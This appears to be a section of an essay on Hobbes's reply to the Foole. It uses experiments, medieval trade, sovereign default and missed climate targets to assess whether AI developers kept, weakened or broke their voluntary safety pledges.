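Punishment is less brittle when it allows forgiveness. Vanderschraaf describes a strategy devised by the economist Robert Sugden, in which an offender regains his innocence by performing a set number of times while his partners give him nothing in return. With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, one round of this lowers the offender's discounted payoff by 2.7, because he gives up a gain of 1 and takes a loss of 2. That is more than the 1 he gained by cheating, so a short punishment can deter him if it is severe enough. But this strategy requires everyone to know when each offender became guilty as well as who the offenders are.

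### The Invisible Foole

Forgiveness and boycotts both fail if nobody can identify the offender. Vanderschraaf's Invisible Foole has a ring that lets him disappear or pass for someone else. Disguised as Clara, he can make a covenant and then vanish when it is his turn to work, so that the neighbors punish her.

One of Vanderschraaf's two replies is that the ring may stop working. People could forgive those who break covenants openly and do penance, but never forgive anyone they discover has used a ring. If exposure is likely enough in each round, and the Foole cares enough about the future, he does better to keep his word. A developer that secretly skipped a safety test would be in a similar position, because it would risk exposure for as long as an employee who knew might speak.

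The other reply works even if the ring never fails. Each time an unknown cheat exploits someone, the victim may lose patience and stop performing with anybody. Her later partners may then do the same, until the Foole has nobody left to exploit. He then suffers for his breaches even though nobody finds out he committed them.

Vanderschraaf considers both replies inconclusive, because the Foole has no guarantee that people will punish so relentlessly. Wolitzky gives further reasons to doubt the second. In a large population, a collapse of trust takes longer to reach the cheat, so he may care less about it. Wolitzky also argues that communities need sanctions aimed at particular individuals if players are even slightly uncertain about one another. The second reply is more plausible for frontier developers, who are few and well known. If the public learned that one of them had faked its safety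 tests, but not which one, it might stop believing any of them.

### A judge who keeps records

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a way for strangers to find out whom to avoid. They had in mind medieval fairs, where a merchant could sell poor goods and never come back. They first prove that if traders never meet twice and know nothing about each other's past, everyone cheats at every opportunity. They then add a judge who has no power to force anyone to pay:

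1. Before trading, each merchant pays to ask the judge whether the other has any unpaid judgments against him.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim can pay to appeal, but only if he asked about his partner beforehand.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards him compensation.
5. The cheat chooses whether to pay. If he refuses, the judge records the debt, and nobody trades honestly with him again.

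Each step gives merchants a selfish reason to do something that protects everyone. They ask about their partners because they can't appeal unless they have asked, and victims appeal because they expect compensation. A cheat pays the penalty if future trade is worth more to him.

In one example, a merchant makes 1 from an honest trade and 7 from cheating, so cheating gains him an extra 6. Asking the judge costs him a third of his honest profit, so at a discount factor of 0.9 his future trade is worth two thirds of 9, which is also 6. A penalty of 6 is therefore just enough to cancel his gain from cheating, and is the most he would pay to keep trading.

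This system never has to exclude a cheat who makes amends, which is close to Hobbes's law about pardoning those who repent. It depends on an honest judge, and Milgrom and colleagues examine only some of the ways a judge might take bribes or extort money. The system may also work better as a model than as an account of history, since Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the most famous of these fairs.

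A developer that decides for itself whether it has followed its safety framework has no such judge. The outside auditors promised under the White House accord could establish some of the facts, but partners can act only on findings they are allowed to see.

*Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (2009) argues that in Hobbes's theory the sovereign, rather than private individuals, should punish every breach without forgiveness. In its example, a Foole gets 6 if she cheats unnoticed and −2 if the sovereign catches and kills her. If the chance of being caught is three in eight, cheating is worth 3 on average, while mutual cooperation is worth 4, so she prefers to cooperate as long as others do. Because the sovereign does the punishing, no neighbour has to give up a profitable deal to punish her.

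### Breakers who have somewhere else to go

Exclusion also does not deter a promise-breaker who can get the same benefits elsewhere. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that under fairly general conditions a small country's reputation for repayment cannot support lending to it, so lenders also need direct sanctions.

Suppose a country borrows in years of bad harvests and repays in good ones. This year it owes £100 million. If it defaults, nobody will lend to it again, but it still has the £100 million. It can invest the money abroad and draw on it, with interest, when the next harvest fails. Even though the lenders have carried out their threat in full, the country can use the money it owed them in place of new loans. This works only if someone abroad will accept its savings and give them back.

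The partial-exclusion formula can include such outlets. Suppose every partner leaves, but the breaker can replace 80 per cent of what they gave him. He loses 0.2 per round instead of 1, and the minimum discount factor at which he does better by keeping his promise rises from 0.5 to 0.83. A developer with a rich parent company would therefore have less to fear from losing outside investors than one that has to raise money every year. Losing access to advanced chips would hurt both if they could not get them elsewhere.

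Cheats can also escape exclusion by finding new partners who know nothing about their past. Wolitzky explains that if players can leave a partner and immediately find an uninformed one, they cannot all cooperate all the time, because a cheat could exploit someone new in every round. One solution is for new partners not to cooperate at first. If players have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each round and *g* is 1, two rounds without cooperation are enough to make cheating and starting again unattractive. A famous developer can hardly find partners who know nothing about its past, although its founders might leave and start a company that has made no promises yet.

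Reputation matters more in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988), where lenders distinguish default with a good excuse from repudiation, which is refusal to pay without one. Countries sometimes default excusably but never repudiate their debts, because a trustworthy reputation is worth more to them than the money they would save. Lenders may still limit how much they lend, especially to a government that cares little about the future.

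Partners may likewise stay with a developer that revises a safety pledge for a good reason but leave one that breaks a pledge without an excuse.

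## Experiments and historical cases outside AI

The formal models assume that some or all partners will leave a known promise-breaker. Real people may stay, because they would lose something by leaving and the broken promise may have hurt somebody else. Experimenters can test this by controlling what each player knows and how much a player loses by shunning someone. The historical cases are harder to interpret, but the people in them had much more at stake than players in an experiment, who stand to lose only a few dollars.

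### Voting people out of a group

In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) created a small version of Hobbes's confederation. They put 128 students at Brown University into groups of 16. In each of 15 rounds, every student received 10 experimental dollars and decided how much to put into a common fund. Each dollar in the fund paid 20 cents to every member, so it was worth $3.20 to the group but only 20 cents to the student who gave it. A selfish student would give nothing and still collect a share of what the others gave.

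Half the students first played without any way to punish one another. They contributed 67 per cent of their money in the first round, 31 per cent in the third and 8 per cent in the last. The same students then played a version in which they could vote to expel members after every round except the last. If at least half the group voted against someone, he spent the rest of the game in a second group, where he received half as much money each round. Contributions began at 83 per cent and reached 98 per cent by round 12. The groups expelled 4.5 of their 16 members on average, and everyone they expelled ranked last or next to last in contributions.

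The other 64 students played the expulsion version twice. The second time, they expelled only 1.25 members on average, and everyone who remained gave everything in rounds 10 through 13. Votes that fell short of a majority worked as warnings, because students who received them usually gave more in the next round.

Students paid a small fee for each successful vote to expel someone, and the group lost whatever that person would have contributed. Most of those expelled had been giving something, about $6 a round on average, which was worth $1.20 a round to each of the others. If all the students had cared only about money, and had known this about one another, none would have voted to expel anyone. But some people will pay to get rid of a freeloader because they resent him, which helps with a problem in the models, where Clara would rather leave the boycotting of Ben to her neighbours.

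Contributions collapsed in the fifteenth round, after which no one could be voted out, much as the argument about last rounds predicts. Cinyabuguma and colleagues infer that fear of expulsion had kept people contributing, and suspect that it had also stopped them from learning to trust one another.

Nobody in this game made a promise, so the students were punishing stinginess rather than promise-breaking. Every voter had also lost money because of the low contributor. A newer experiment, *Voting on the Threat of Exclusion in a Public Goods Experiment* by Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger, let groups decide whether to have an exclusion rule. A significant share of the groups chose one even when it cost them something, and support grew over time. Contributions rose partly because the groups removed low contributors and partly because high contributors kept giving more under the rule.

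### Choosing partners one at a time

An AI developer's investors, customers and engineers each decide separately whether to stay, without a collective vote. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) describes an experiment in which participants also made this decision separately. Nearly 800 volunteers took part, in groups of 20 to 30, according to the Harvard Gazette (2011).

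The volunteers played a cooperation game with the people they were linked to. When they could change these links often, they tended to drop players who did not cooperate and link to players who did. Cooperation stayed high in these groups, but it did not last in groups whose members could rarely or never change partners. Rand told the Harvard Gazette that shunned non-cooperators were twice as likely to become cooperative. Shunning can therefore make people more cooperative as well as exclude them, even when nobody organises it.

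*Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* describes a follow-up with 1,529 participants in 90 groups, which tested the full range of rates at which players could change partners. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate rate, so more freedom to leave does not always increase cooperation. A cloud provider with a five-year contract is near the slow end of the range, whereas a customer who pays for an AI model by the month can leave quickly.

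In these networks, a player who refused to cooperate took something from the same people who then cut him off. This is not enough to support Hobbes, who expects a man's confederates to fear him even when he has betrayed only one of them. ScienceBlog's *Study Challenges 'Once a Cheater, Always a Cheater'* reports seven experiments, with more than 1,700 participants, on how people judge someone who has betrayed a third person. Participants generally trusted betrayers less, as Hobbes would expect, but their judgement shifted significantly if they had gained from the betrayal. When a developer drops a safeguard to release a model sooner, many of its customers and investors gain, so they may go on trusting it.

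### Trust after a broken promise

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) comes closest to testing how much a broken promise harms the person who breaks it, because it compares breaking a promise with the same bad behaviour without one. Each of the 262 participants received $6 a round and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If passed on, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers scripted the partner's decisions so that he returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five.

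Half the participants received a note from the partner promising to return $12, then another before round two saying that this time he really would. The other half received no promise but saw the partner make the same two selfish decisions.

The false promises at first raised the share of participants who passed their money in the second round by 35 percentage points. But among participants who received no further messages, the researchers estimated that long-run trust would be 37 points lower after a broken promise. Their figures imply that about 52 per cent would keep passing money to a partner who had broken a promise, compared with 89 per cent for a partner who had been selfish without promising anything.

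The breach made the partner money at first but left him worse off overall. Averaged over all the later messages, a partner who broke his promises would have made $3.57 more per round than one who stayed silent in the first two rounds, but $2.53 less per round in the next four. By the third of those four rounds, he would have lost all he had gained from the false promises.

Before round three, some partners promised to return $9 from then on. This promise raised trust in that round by 58 points when the partner had made no earlier promise, but by only about 7 when he had already broken one. An apology alone had no significant effect in either case. A new promise added nothing once participants had seen several rounds of fair treatment. By the same reasoning, a developer that replaces a broken pledge should expect little credit for the new one until it has kept it for a while.

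Even so, about half the participants would eventually have trusted the promise-breaker again, and they would have profited, since passing him $6 now brought back $9. The experiment made it easier for him to regain trust in one respect, because participants saw what he would have returned even in rounds when they refused to deal with him. Someone whom others have actually excluded has no such chance to show that he has reformed. The players were also strangers, and Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a betrayal may do more harm in an established relationship.

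*Promises and lies* may also understate how well promises and apologies can restore trust. *Predictable and predictive emotions* starts from the observation that people known to have breached a stranger's trust often regain it through promises and apologies alone. Its participants decided whether to apologise, whereas Schweitzer and colleagues used the same brief apology for everyone. People who choose when and how to apologise may do so more effectively.

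Whether the promise-breaker has an excuse also matters. *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025) found that people mostly kept their promises when they could not deny responsibility for breaking them, and contrasted this with situations that offered a plausible excuse. A developer that has reserved the right to revise its pledge already has such an excuse.

### The Maghribi traders

In the eleventh century, merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business around the Mediterranean through agents in distant ports. An agent could sell a merchant's goods, keep some of the money and blame the market. According to the economist Avner Greif, the merchants controlled their agents by sharing information and collectively refusing to employ any agent who had cheated one of them.

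Greif's evidence came from the Cairo Geniza, a large collection of medieval documents that a synagogue preserved. *Did Avner Greif Misread the Geniza Documents?* (Klein, 2008) summarises Greif's argument that close social ties, repeated dealings and careful records allowed the traders to cooperate without a state to enforce their agreements. If Greif is right, these traders are the best historical example of what Hobbes describes, because merchants shunned a man for breaking his word to someone else even though they had lost nothing themselves.

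Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, call this account untenable. They argue that none of the examples cited as evidence of the coalition shows that it existed, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. They accept that some of the traders had networks of trusted associates, which helped with informal enforcement.

Greif answered his critics in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008). He argued that the law had only a marginal role in long-distance trade, and that many of the legal actions they cited had nothing to do with trade. He also objected that they relied on anecdotes and their reading of other historians, while he had quantitatively analyzed all the available primary sources.

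Greif's reply makes a stronger case that traders rarely sued their agents than that a coalition of traders punished cheats. If lawsuits were rare, something else must have kept agents honest, but it need not have been exclusion by the whole group. Each merchant might have employed people whom he or his friends already trusted, which is roughly the network of personal ties that Edwards and Ogilvie accept. To show that the whole group shunned cheats, one would need cases in which merchants with no connection to the victim turned down a useful agent because he had cheated. There are therefore good grounds for thinking that a cheat lost the business of his victim and the victim's friends, but weaker grounds for thinking that he lost everyone's.

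Even on Greif's account, the merchants had a selfish reason to care, because an agent who had stolen from one of them could later steal from another in the same way.

### Governments that stopped repaying their debts

A government that defaults on a foreign loan is in almost exactly the position that Hobbes and the Foole argue about. The lender has already kept its side of the agreement by handing over the money, and no higher power can easily make the government repay it. Everyone in the market soon hears of the default, so the government cannot rely on secrecy.

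In *Beyond Market Exclusion*, Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025) examined 54,881 loans and bonds that private foreign lenders provided to 120 developing and emerging economies between 1970 and 2020. Half of the governments that defaulted had new credit from at least one lender within nine months, and 61 per cent had it within a year. Earlier studies had put the typical period without credit at three to seven years. More than three quarters of the defaulters borrowed again before they had reached a final settlement with the lenders they had failed to pay.

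The earlier studies went wrong because they looked at each country's total debt. Ecuador, which defaulted in 1999, seemed to have no access to credit until 2005 because it paid back more to private foreign lenders than it borrowed from them for six years in a row. But some lenders provided new money throughout, including loans of close to $100 million in 2003 and 2004 from groups of banks led by Deutsche Bank and BBVA. When Graf von Luckner and Horn applied the older method to their own data, they got a typical exclusion of 36 months instead of nine.

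Defaulters still paid a heavy price:

- On average, more than half of a government's private foreign lenders never lent to it again.
- New credit fell by 53 per cent on average. It was lowest around the fourth year, when it was down by as much as 90 per cent, and it took more than a decade to recover fully.
- More than half the defaulters did not manage to sell a new international bond within ten years.
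- Interest rates on new loans rose by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, three to five years after the default.

The small rise in interest rates is misleading on its own. Governments seem to have borrowed less instead of paying much more, and the rates leave out loans that were never made because they were too expensive. Lenders may also have asked for fees or collateral that the data do not show.

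Cruces and Trebesch (2013), in *Sovereign Defaults*, add that lenders respond to how badly a government treated them. They studied 180 debt restructurings in 68 countries. Where investors had lost more, the government later paid significantly higher interest on its bonds and went longer without access to credit. Even if their measure of access overstates how long exclusion lasted, the pattern suggests that creditors distinguish between governments that repay most of what they owe and those that repay very little. Graf von Luckner and Horn also found that some of the longest exclusions followed very large losses, such as creditors' 90 per cent loss in Mauritania.

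Some of this damage might have happened without a default, since governments often default during crises that would frighten lenders anyway. Graf von Luckner and Horn compared each lender's loans to the defaulter with its loans to other countries in the same year. This comparison rules out a general cutback by the lender as the explanation, but not trouble specific to the defaulting country.

The new lenders matter most for Hobbes's argument because their loans count against his claim that only the ignorant will deal with a known breaker. Most of the new money came from lenders that specialise in troubled borrowers. They knew about the default, and lending to such governments was their business, so it is hard to say that they acted by mistake. They are in Clara's position when she agrees to work with Ben after hearing what he did to Anna. A government that had studied the record could have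 predicted that someone would lend to it.

Hobbes was wrong about full exclusion, at least among lenders since 1970, but a breach can be imprudent without it. Under the formula for partial exclusion, a government that loses 53 per cent of the benefit of credit in every later year loses the equivalent of 4.8 normal years' benefit, at a discount factor of 0.9. The real loss eventually fades, and the benefit of credit may not fall in proportion to its amount, but the loss is still large. A government with little to gain by default therefore has good reason to pay.

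Bond buyers shunned defaulters for much longer than banks did, helped at one time by a London Stock Exchange rule. In 1827, after Spain tried to list a new bond while still in default on old ones, the exchange's committee refused to recognise dealings in new bonds from any government in default. The rule meant that each buyer no longer had to decide alone whether to pass up a profitable bond for the sake of the others.

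### Climate targets that were due in 2020

A company that sets a target for cutting carbon emissions usually makes its promise to the public, with no contract and no penalty for missing it. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (*Nature Climate Change*), followed 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and another 320 (31 per cent) had targets that disappeared from their later reports, so readers could not learn the outcome, while the remaining 633 did neither.

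Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reported that when 2020 arrived, the financial statements of Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its target for that year. By then the airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. A company that does this partly revises its promise and partly hides the outcome, because it announces the new target without saying whether it met the old one.

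Almost nobody reacted to the 88 failures, and the media covered only three of them. The researchers' own summary, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, reports no significant change in the companies' share returns or trading volumes, and no significant negative effect on the tone of their media coverage, their environmental scores or shareholder proposals. Yet the working-paper version, *Accountability of corporate emissions reduction targets*, reports that media coverage and environmental scores improved significantly when companies first reported their 2020 targets. As the Foole would hope, the companies kept the better reputation they had gained by promising, even after they failed.

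Hobbes has two possible defences. A target is weaker than a covenant, since it states an aim, and some companies may have tried honestly and failed. The researchers also think that lack of awareness may explain the weak response. But Hobbes also says that nobody can count on other people's ignorance, and these companies could have done so quite safely. If media coverage is the only way to be found out, and the media covered three of the 88 failures, the chance of discovery is 3.4 per cent. In the Covenant Game, with a gain of 1 and full exclusion, keeping faith would then be the better choice only at a discount factor of about 0.97 or more.

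The lack of a significant reaction does not prove that investors did not react, because with only 88 failures, ordinary market movements could hide a small fall in share prices. The result is stronger evidence that nothing like exclusion took place, since a widespread withdrawal by investors would have been hard to miss.

Companies continue to make climate promises. Jones (2026) found in *Emission Impossible* that 84 per cent of the large American companies in the S&P 500 disclosed a climate target in 2025, and warned that many of these targets are at risk.

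### Where AI developers fit

| Case | Whom the breach harmed | Who could exclude the breaker | Did they know of the breach? | The breaker's alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion experiment | Every member of the group | The same members, by vote | Yes | A poorer group |
| Maghribi agents, on Greif's account | The merchant who employed the agent | Every merchant in the coalition | Yes, through shared information | Work outside the coalition, if he could find it |
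| Defaulting governments | Existing lenders | All foreign lenders | Yes | Lenders that specialise in troubled borrowers |
| Missed climate targets | The public | Investors, customers and staff | Seldom | Hardly needed, since few people reacted |
| AI safety pledges | Mainly the public, sometimes staff or a government | Investors, customers, staff, suppliers and governments | Usually for an open revision, less often for a skipped test | Other investors and customers, but few other sources of advanced chips |

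The climate case is the closest to AI because most AI safety pledges are also promises to the public that a company writes for itself, and the partners who could punish a breach are seldom harmed by it. The lenders and merchants had a stronger motive to stop dealing with a promise-breaker, since they risked the same loss themselves.

An engineer who joined a company because of its safety pledge is more like a player in the network experiment than a shareholder in an airline. If the company breaks the pledge, she loses something she was promised, and she can leave easily if rival companies want to hire her.

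People also watch AI developers more closely than they watched the climate companies. Following a thousand companies' emissions targets is hard, but one person can read a dozen safety frameworks and compare each new version with the last. If investors and customers ignored missed climate targets only because they had not heard about them, they should react more strongly when a well-known AI developer openly drops a pledge. If they ignored the missed targets because they were not harmed by the failures, the extra publicity should make little difference.

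## Audits of which promises were kept, weakened or broken

To check whether AI developers kept their safety pledges, several research groups have compared the pledges with what the companies later published. Among the leading developers, they found few clear breaches but many pledges that companies had weakened before having to meet them.

### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording, such as whether a company reports its model's limitations. Two team members independently answered every question for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. Their answers matched in 363 of 480 cases, or about 76 per cent,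 and the whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the first group's business better. If so, some companies scored well by doing what they would have done anyway, and their scores can't be used to test the Foole's advice.

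Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but 17 fits its results for each company.) Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two of the three possible points. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to deal with threats from its own staff.

A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public document proving that it did. The scores could look the same if twelve companies protected their weights well and only five said so. A company may have a good reason to keep quiet, since a description of its defences could help a thief. Some of the eleven hardly develop their own models, so this promise never suited them.

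Companies can also fairly object that only the sixth of the eight points required them to publish anything. Missing disclosures under that point are closer to a breach. OpenAI, for example, received no credit for reporting its main model's limitations or suitable uses, though a company could still argue about how much detail the promise required.

The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for helping users identify AI-made sound and images, but half the companies passed automatically because they made no models that produce either.

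Asking the companies directly can fill some of the gaps. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier check in which *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories about their commitments a year after they signed. The six that replied gave evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of sharing information or rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Outsiders cannot confirm such answers, so Wang and colleagues want future commitments to require evidence that the public can verify.

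### Signatories that published no framework

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set the summit in France as the deadline for publishing a safety framework. The law firm Freshfields expected the summit to take place in early 2025.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework and six as not having published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung fall between the two groups. IBM summarised its existing rules for governing AI without setting out how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

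Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu signed in May 2024, so they had about nine months before the deadline. 01.AI and Minimax signed later and may have had much less time, since the UK and Republic of Korea governments were still adding names in February 2025. But the deadline has long passed for all six. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no framework in mid-2026.

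These are the clearest breaches in any of the audits, because the promise was in force, it had a date, and anyone can see, without access to a company's private records, that it published nothing. But none of the six is among the few companies that train the most capable models, so their failures are weak evidence of what those companies would do.

### What the published frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that did appear from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18.

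A company might object that a young science cannot follow the rules of nuclear power. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural for such a new field, but they calculated that a company would score 54 per cent, three times the median, if it matched the best existing framework on each criterion. Most companies could therefore promise much more than they do, unless measures that work at one company would not work at another.

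The scores measure what a company has written down, so a careless company with a detailed framework can outscore a careful one with a brief framework. This affects the rankings. Meta came slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, with 21 per cent against 20, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. Scoring also takes judgement, and Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped to write G42's framework, the one that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score.

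The wording matters more than the ranking for testing Hobbes's reply. Like xAI's, most of the frameworks are loosely worded, using "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps such as pausing development.

Two companies changed their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both made some of their promises weaker:

- In February 2025, xAI undertook to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers. By August it had dropped the first promise and changed the second to say that it "may notify" them.
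- Google DeepMind had said that it would update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, as it learned more. In version 3.0 of its framework, it says that it may do so if it thinks this necessary. It also replaced a threshold that gave an example, AI that doubles the 2020–2024 rate of progress in AI research, with one that refers only to "historical rates".

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They note that a company might simplify a document while improving its private practices, and that an outsider cannot tell this apart from a real retreat. Both companies had promised at Seoul to explain such changes publicly, so an unexplained revision may break that separate promise.

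### Competitor clauses

Several companies have included provisions about their rivals in their safety frameworks. They can do this in two ways, one of which is much easier for outsiders to notice.

The more visible way is an explicit exception, such as the one OpenAI added in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. Anthropic had a similar clause from 2024 until it rewrote its policy in 2026.

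The other way is to define danger by comparison with what already exists. Stelling and colleagues point out that Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and that Google DeepMind can now consider how much risk its model adds to that of its competitors' models. Under this kind of rule, a company never has to announce that it is using an exception, because the threshold may not apply once a rival has released something equally dangerous.

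The case for competitor clauses is that if a careful company stops alone, it may achieve nothing except letting a careless one take the lead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

Promises that depend on what competitors do can lapse one after another. Suppose three developers each promise to keep a safeguard for as long as the others do. If one drops it, that developer breaks its promise, but the other two can then drop it without breaking theirs. If the first company to drop the safeguard never promised to keep it, all the developers can abandon it without anyone breaking a promise.

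### The Future of Life Institute's index

The most recent audit covers conduct as well as documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings up to 3 June 2026. It also sent them a questionnaire, which all but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in their areas of expertise, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first, and no company scored above a C+.

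The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause if their models approached a danger line. They criticised Anthropic for giving up its unilateral commitment and OpenAI for its competitor clause. They said Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

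The institute has strong views on this subject. In 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and its index gives credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Its grades on safety frameworks relied on SaferAI's criteria and evidence, so they do not support the results of Stelling and colleagues fully independently. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are true.

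The finding about pause pledges is less subjective than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. Meta's case is the least settled of the four. In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still quoted Meta's promise to stop development, which suggests the change came in the first half of 2026.

All four companies revised their pledges, but the finding does not show that any of them breached one.

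### The main cases by date

Companies seldom report their own failures to keep a pledge, but Anthropic did in October 2024, when it reviewed its compliance after a year under its first policy. It admitted to several shortfalls, which its website still lists (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The company said these lapses posed minimal risk. Its new policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

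This table applies the same labels to every company.

| Date | Promise | What happened | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 onwards | OpenAI: a fifth of the computing power it had secured, over four years, for research on controlling very capable AI | OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that it had never come close to receiving that share | Disputed |
| October 2024 | Anthropic: tests every three months, by set methods | Anthropic reported one late round and several gaps in method | Lateness and minor breach |
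| February 2025 | Six Seoul signatories: a framework by the summit in France | They published none | Breach |
| February 2025 | Google: no AI for weapons | Google removed the pledge from its principles | Revision |
| February to August 2025 | xAI: a framework by the same summit | xAI published a draft in February and the final version in August | Lateness |
| March to April 2025 | Google: a report on each significant new model | The first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after the public could use the model | Lateness, which Google disputed |
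| April 2025 | OpenAI: its safeguards for high-risk models | OpenAI added a competitor clause | Revision |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: its standard for protecting model weights | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard in the month it first applied it | Revision |
| July 2025 | xAI: to share its test results | xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of such results | Breach, if the February draft was in force |
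| September 2025 | Google DeepMind: its thresholds and safety cases | Google DeepMind made them vaguer and allowed comparison with competitors | Revision, perhaps without the explanation that Seoul required |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: to pause without adequate safeguards | Anthropic dropped the general commitment | Revision |
| By June 2026 | Meta: to stop development at its critical threshold | The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Meta had retreated | Revision |

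OpenAI's promise of computing power is hard to check because only OpenAI can see how it divides its computers among its researchers. People familiar with the safety team told Fortune that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. But the four-year period of the promise does not end until July 2027, and OpenAI could count safety research by other teams. There would be much less to dispute if the company had published yearly figures.

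The disagreement over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about what counts as a release. Google called the first version experimental and said it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. If that label is enough to postpone a report, a company can make a model available to the public and choose for itself when the promise begins to apply. This matters even if a three-week delay may not seem serious because the White House text sets no deadline.

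Google's 2018 pledge on weapons had no end date. When Google dropped it, the company said that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Google had never covenanted with the public to keep its principles forever, but an engineer who joined because of them has a stronger claim than the public, like the runners in Hobbes's race. The institute found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses.

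xAI's draft framework of February 2025 set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework, which it published in August. Either the draft was binding and xAI exceeded its own limit before removing it, or the draft was not binding and xAI released Grok 4 with no framework in force, months after it had promised to have one.

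### Anthropic's version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped the best-known pause commitment in the industry. Earlier versions set capability thresholds, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and matched them with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised that if a model was going to reach a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would stop training or releasing the model until they were.

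Anthropic's old pause commitment always had exceptions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let the company loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, went much further. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to act. This broad exception was in place for sixteen months before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment.

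| Situation | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready | Pause, unless the competitor clause applies | No general duty to pause |
| Anthropic has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model | Same rule | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it is safe | Same rule | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
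| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | No specific rule | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| Protection of model weights against hostile states | Required at higher levels | Recommended for the whole industry |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. In version 3.0, Anthropic applies it to a model that could produce in one year what took two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace.

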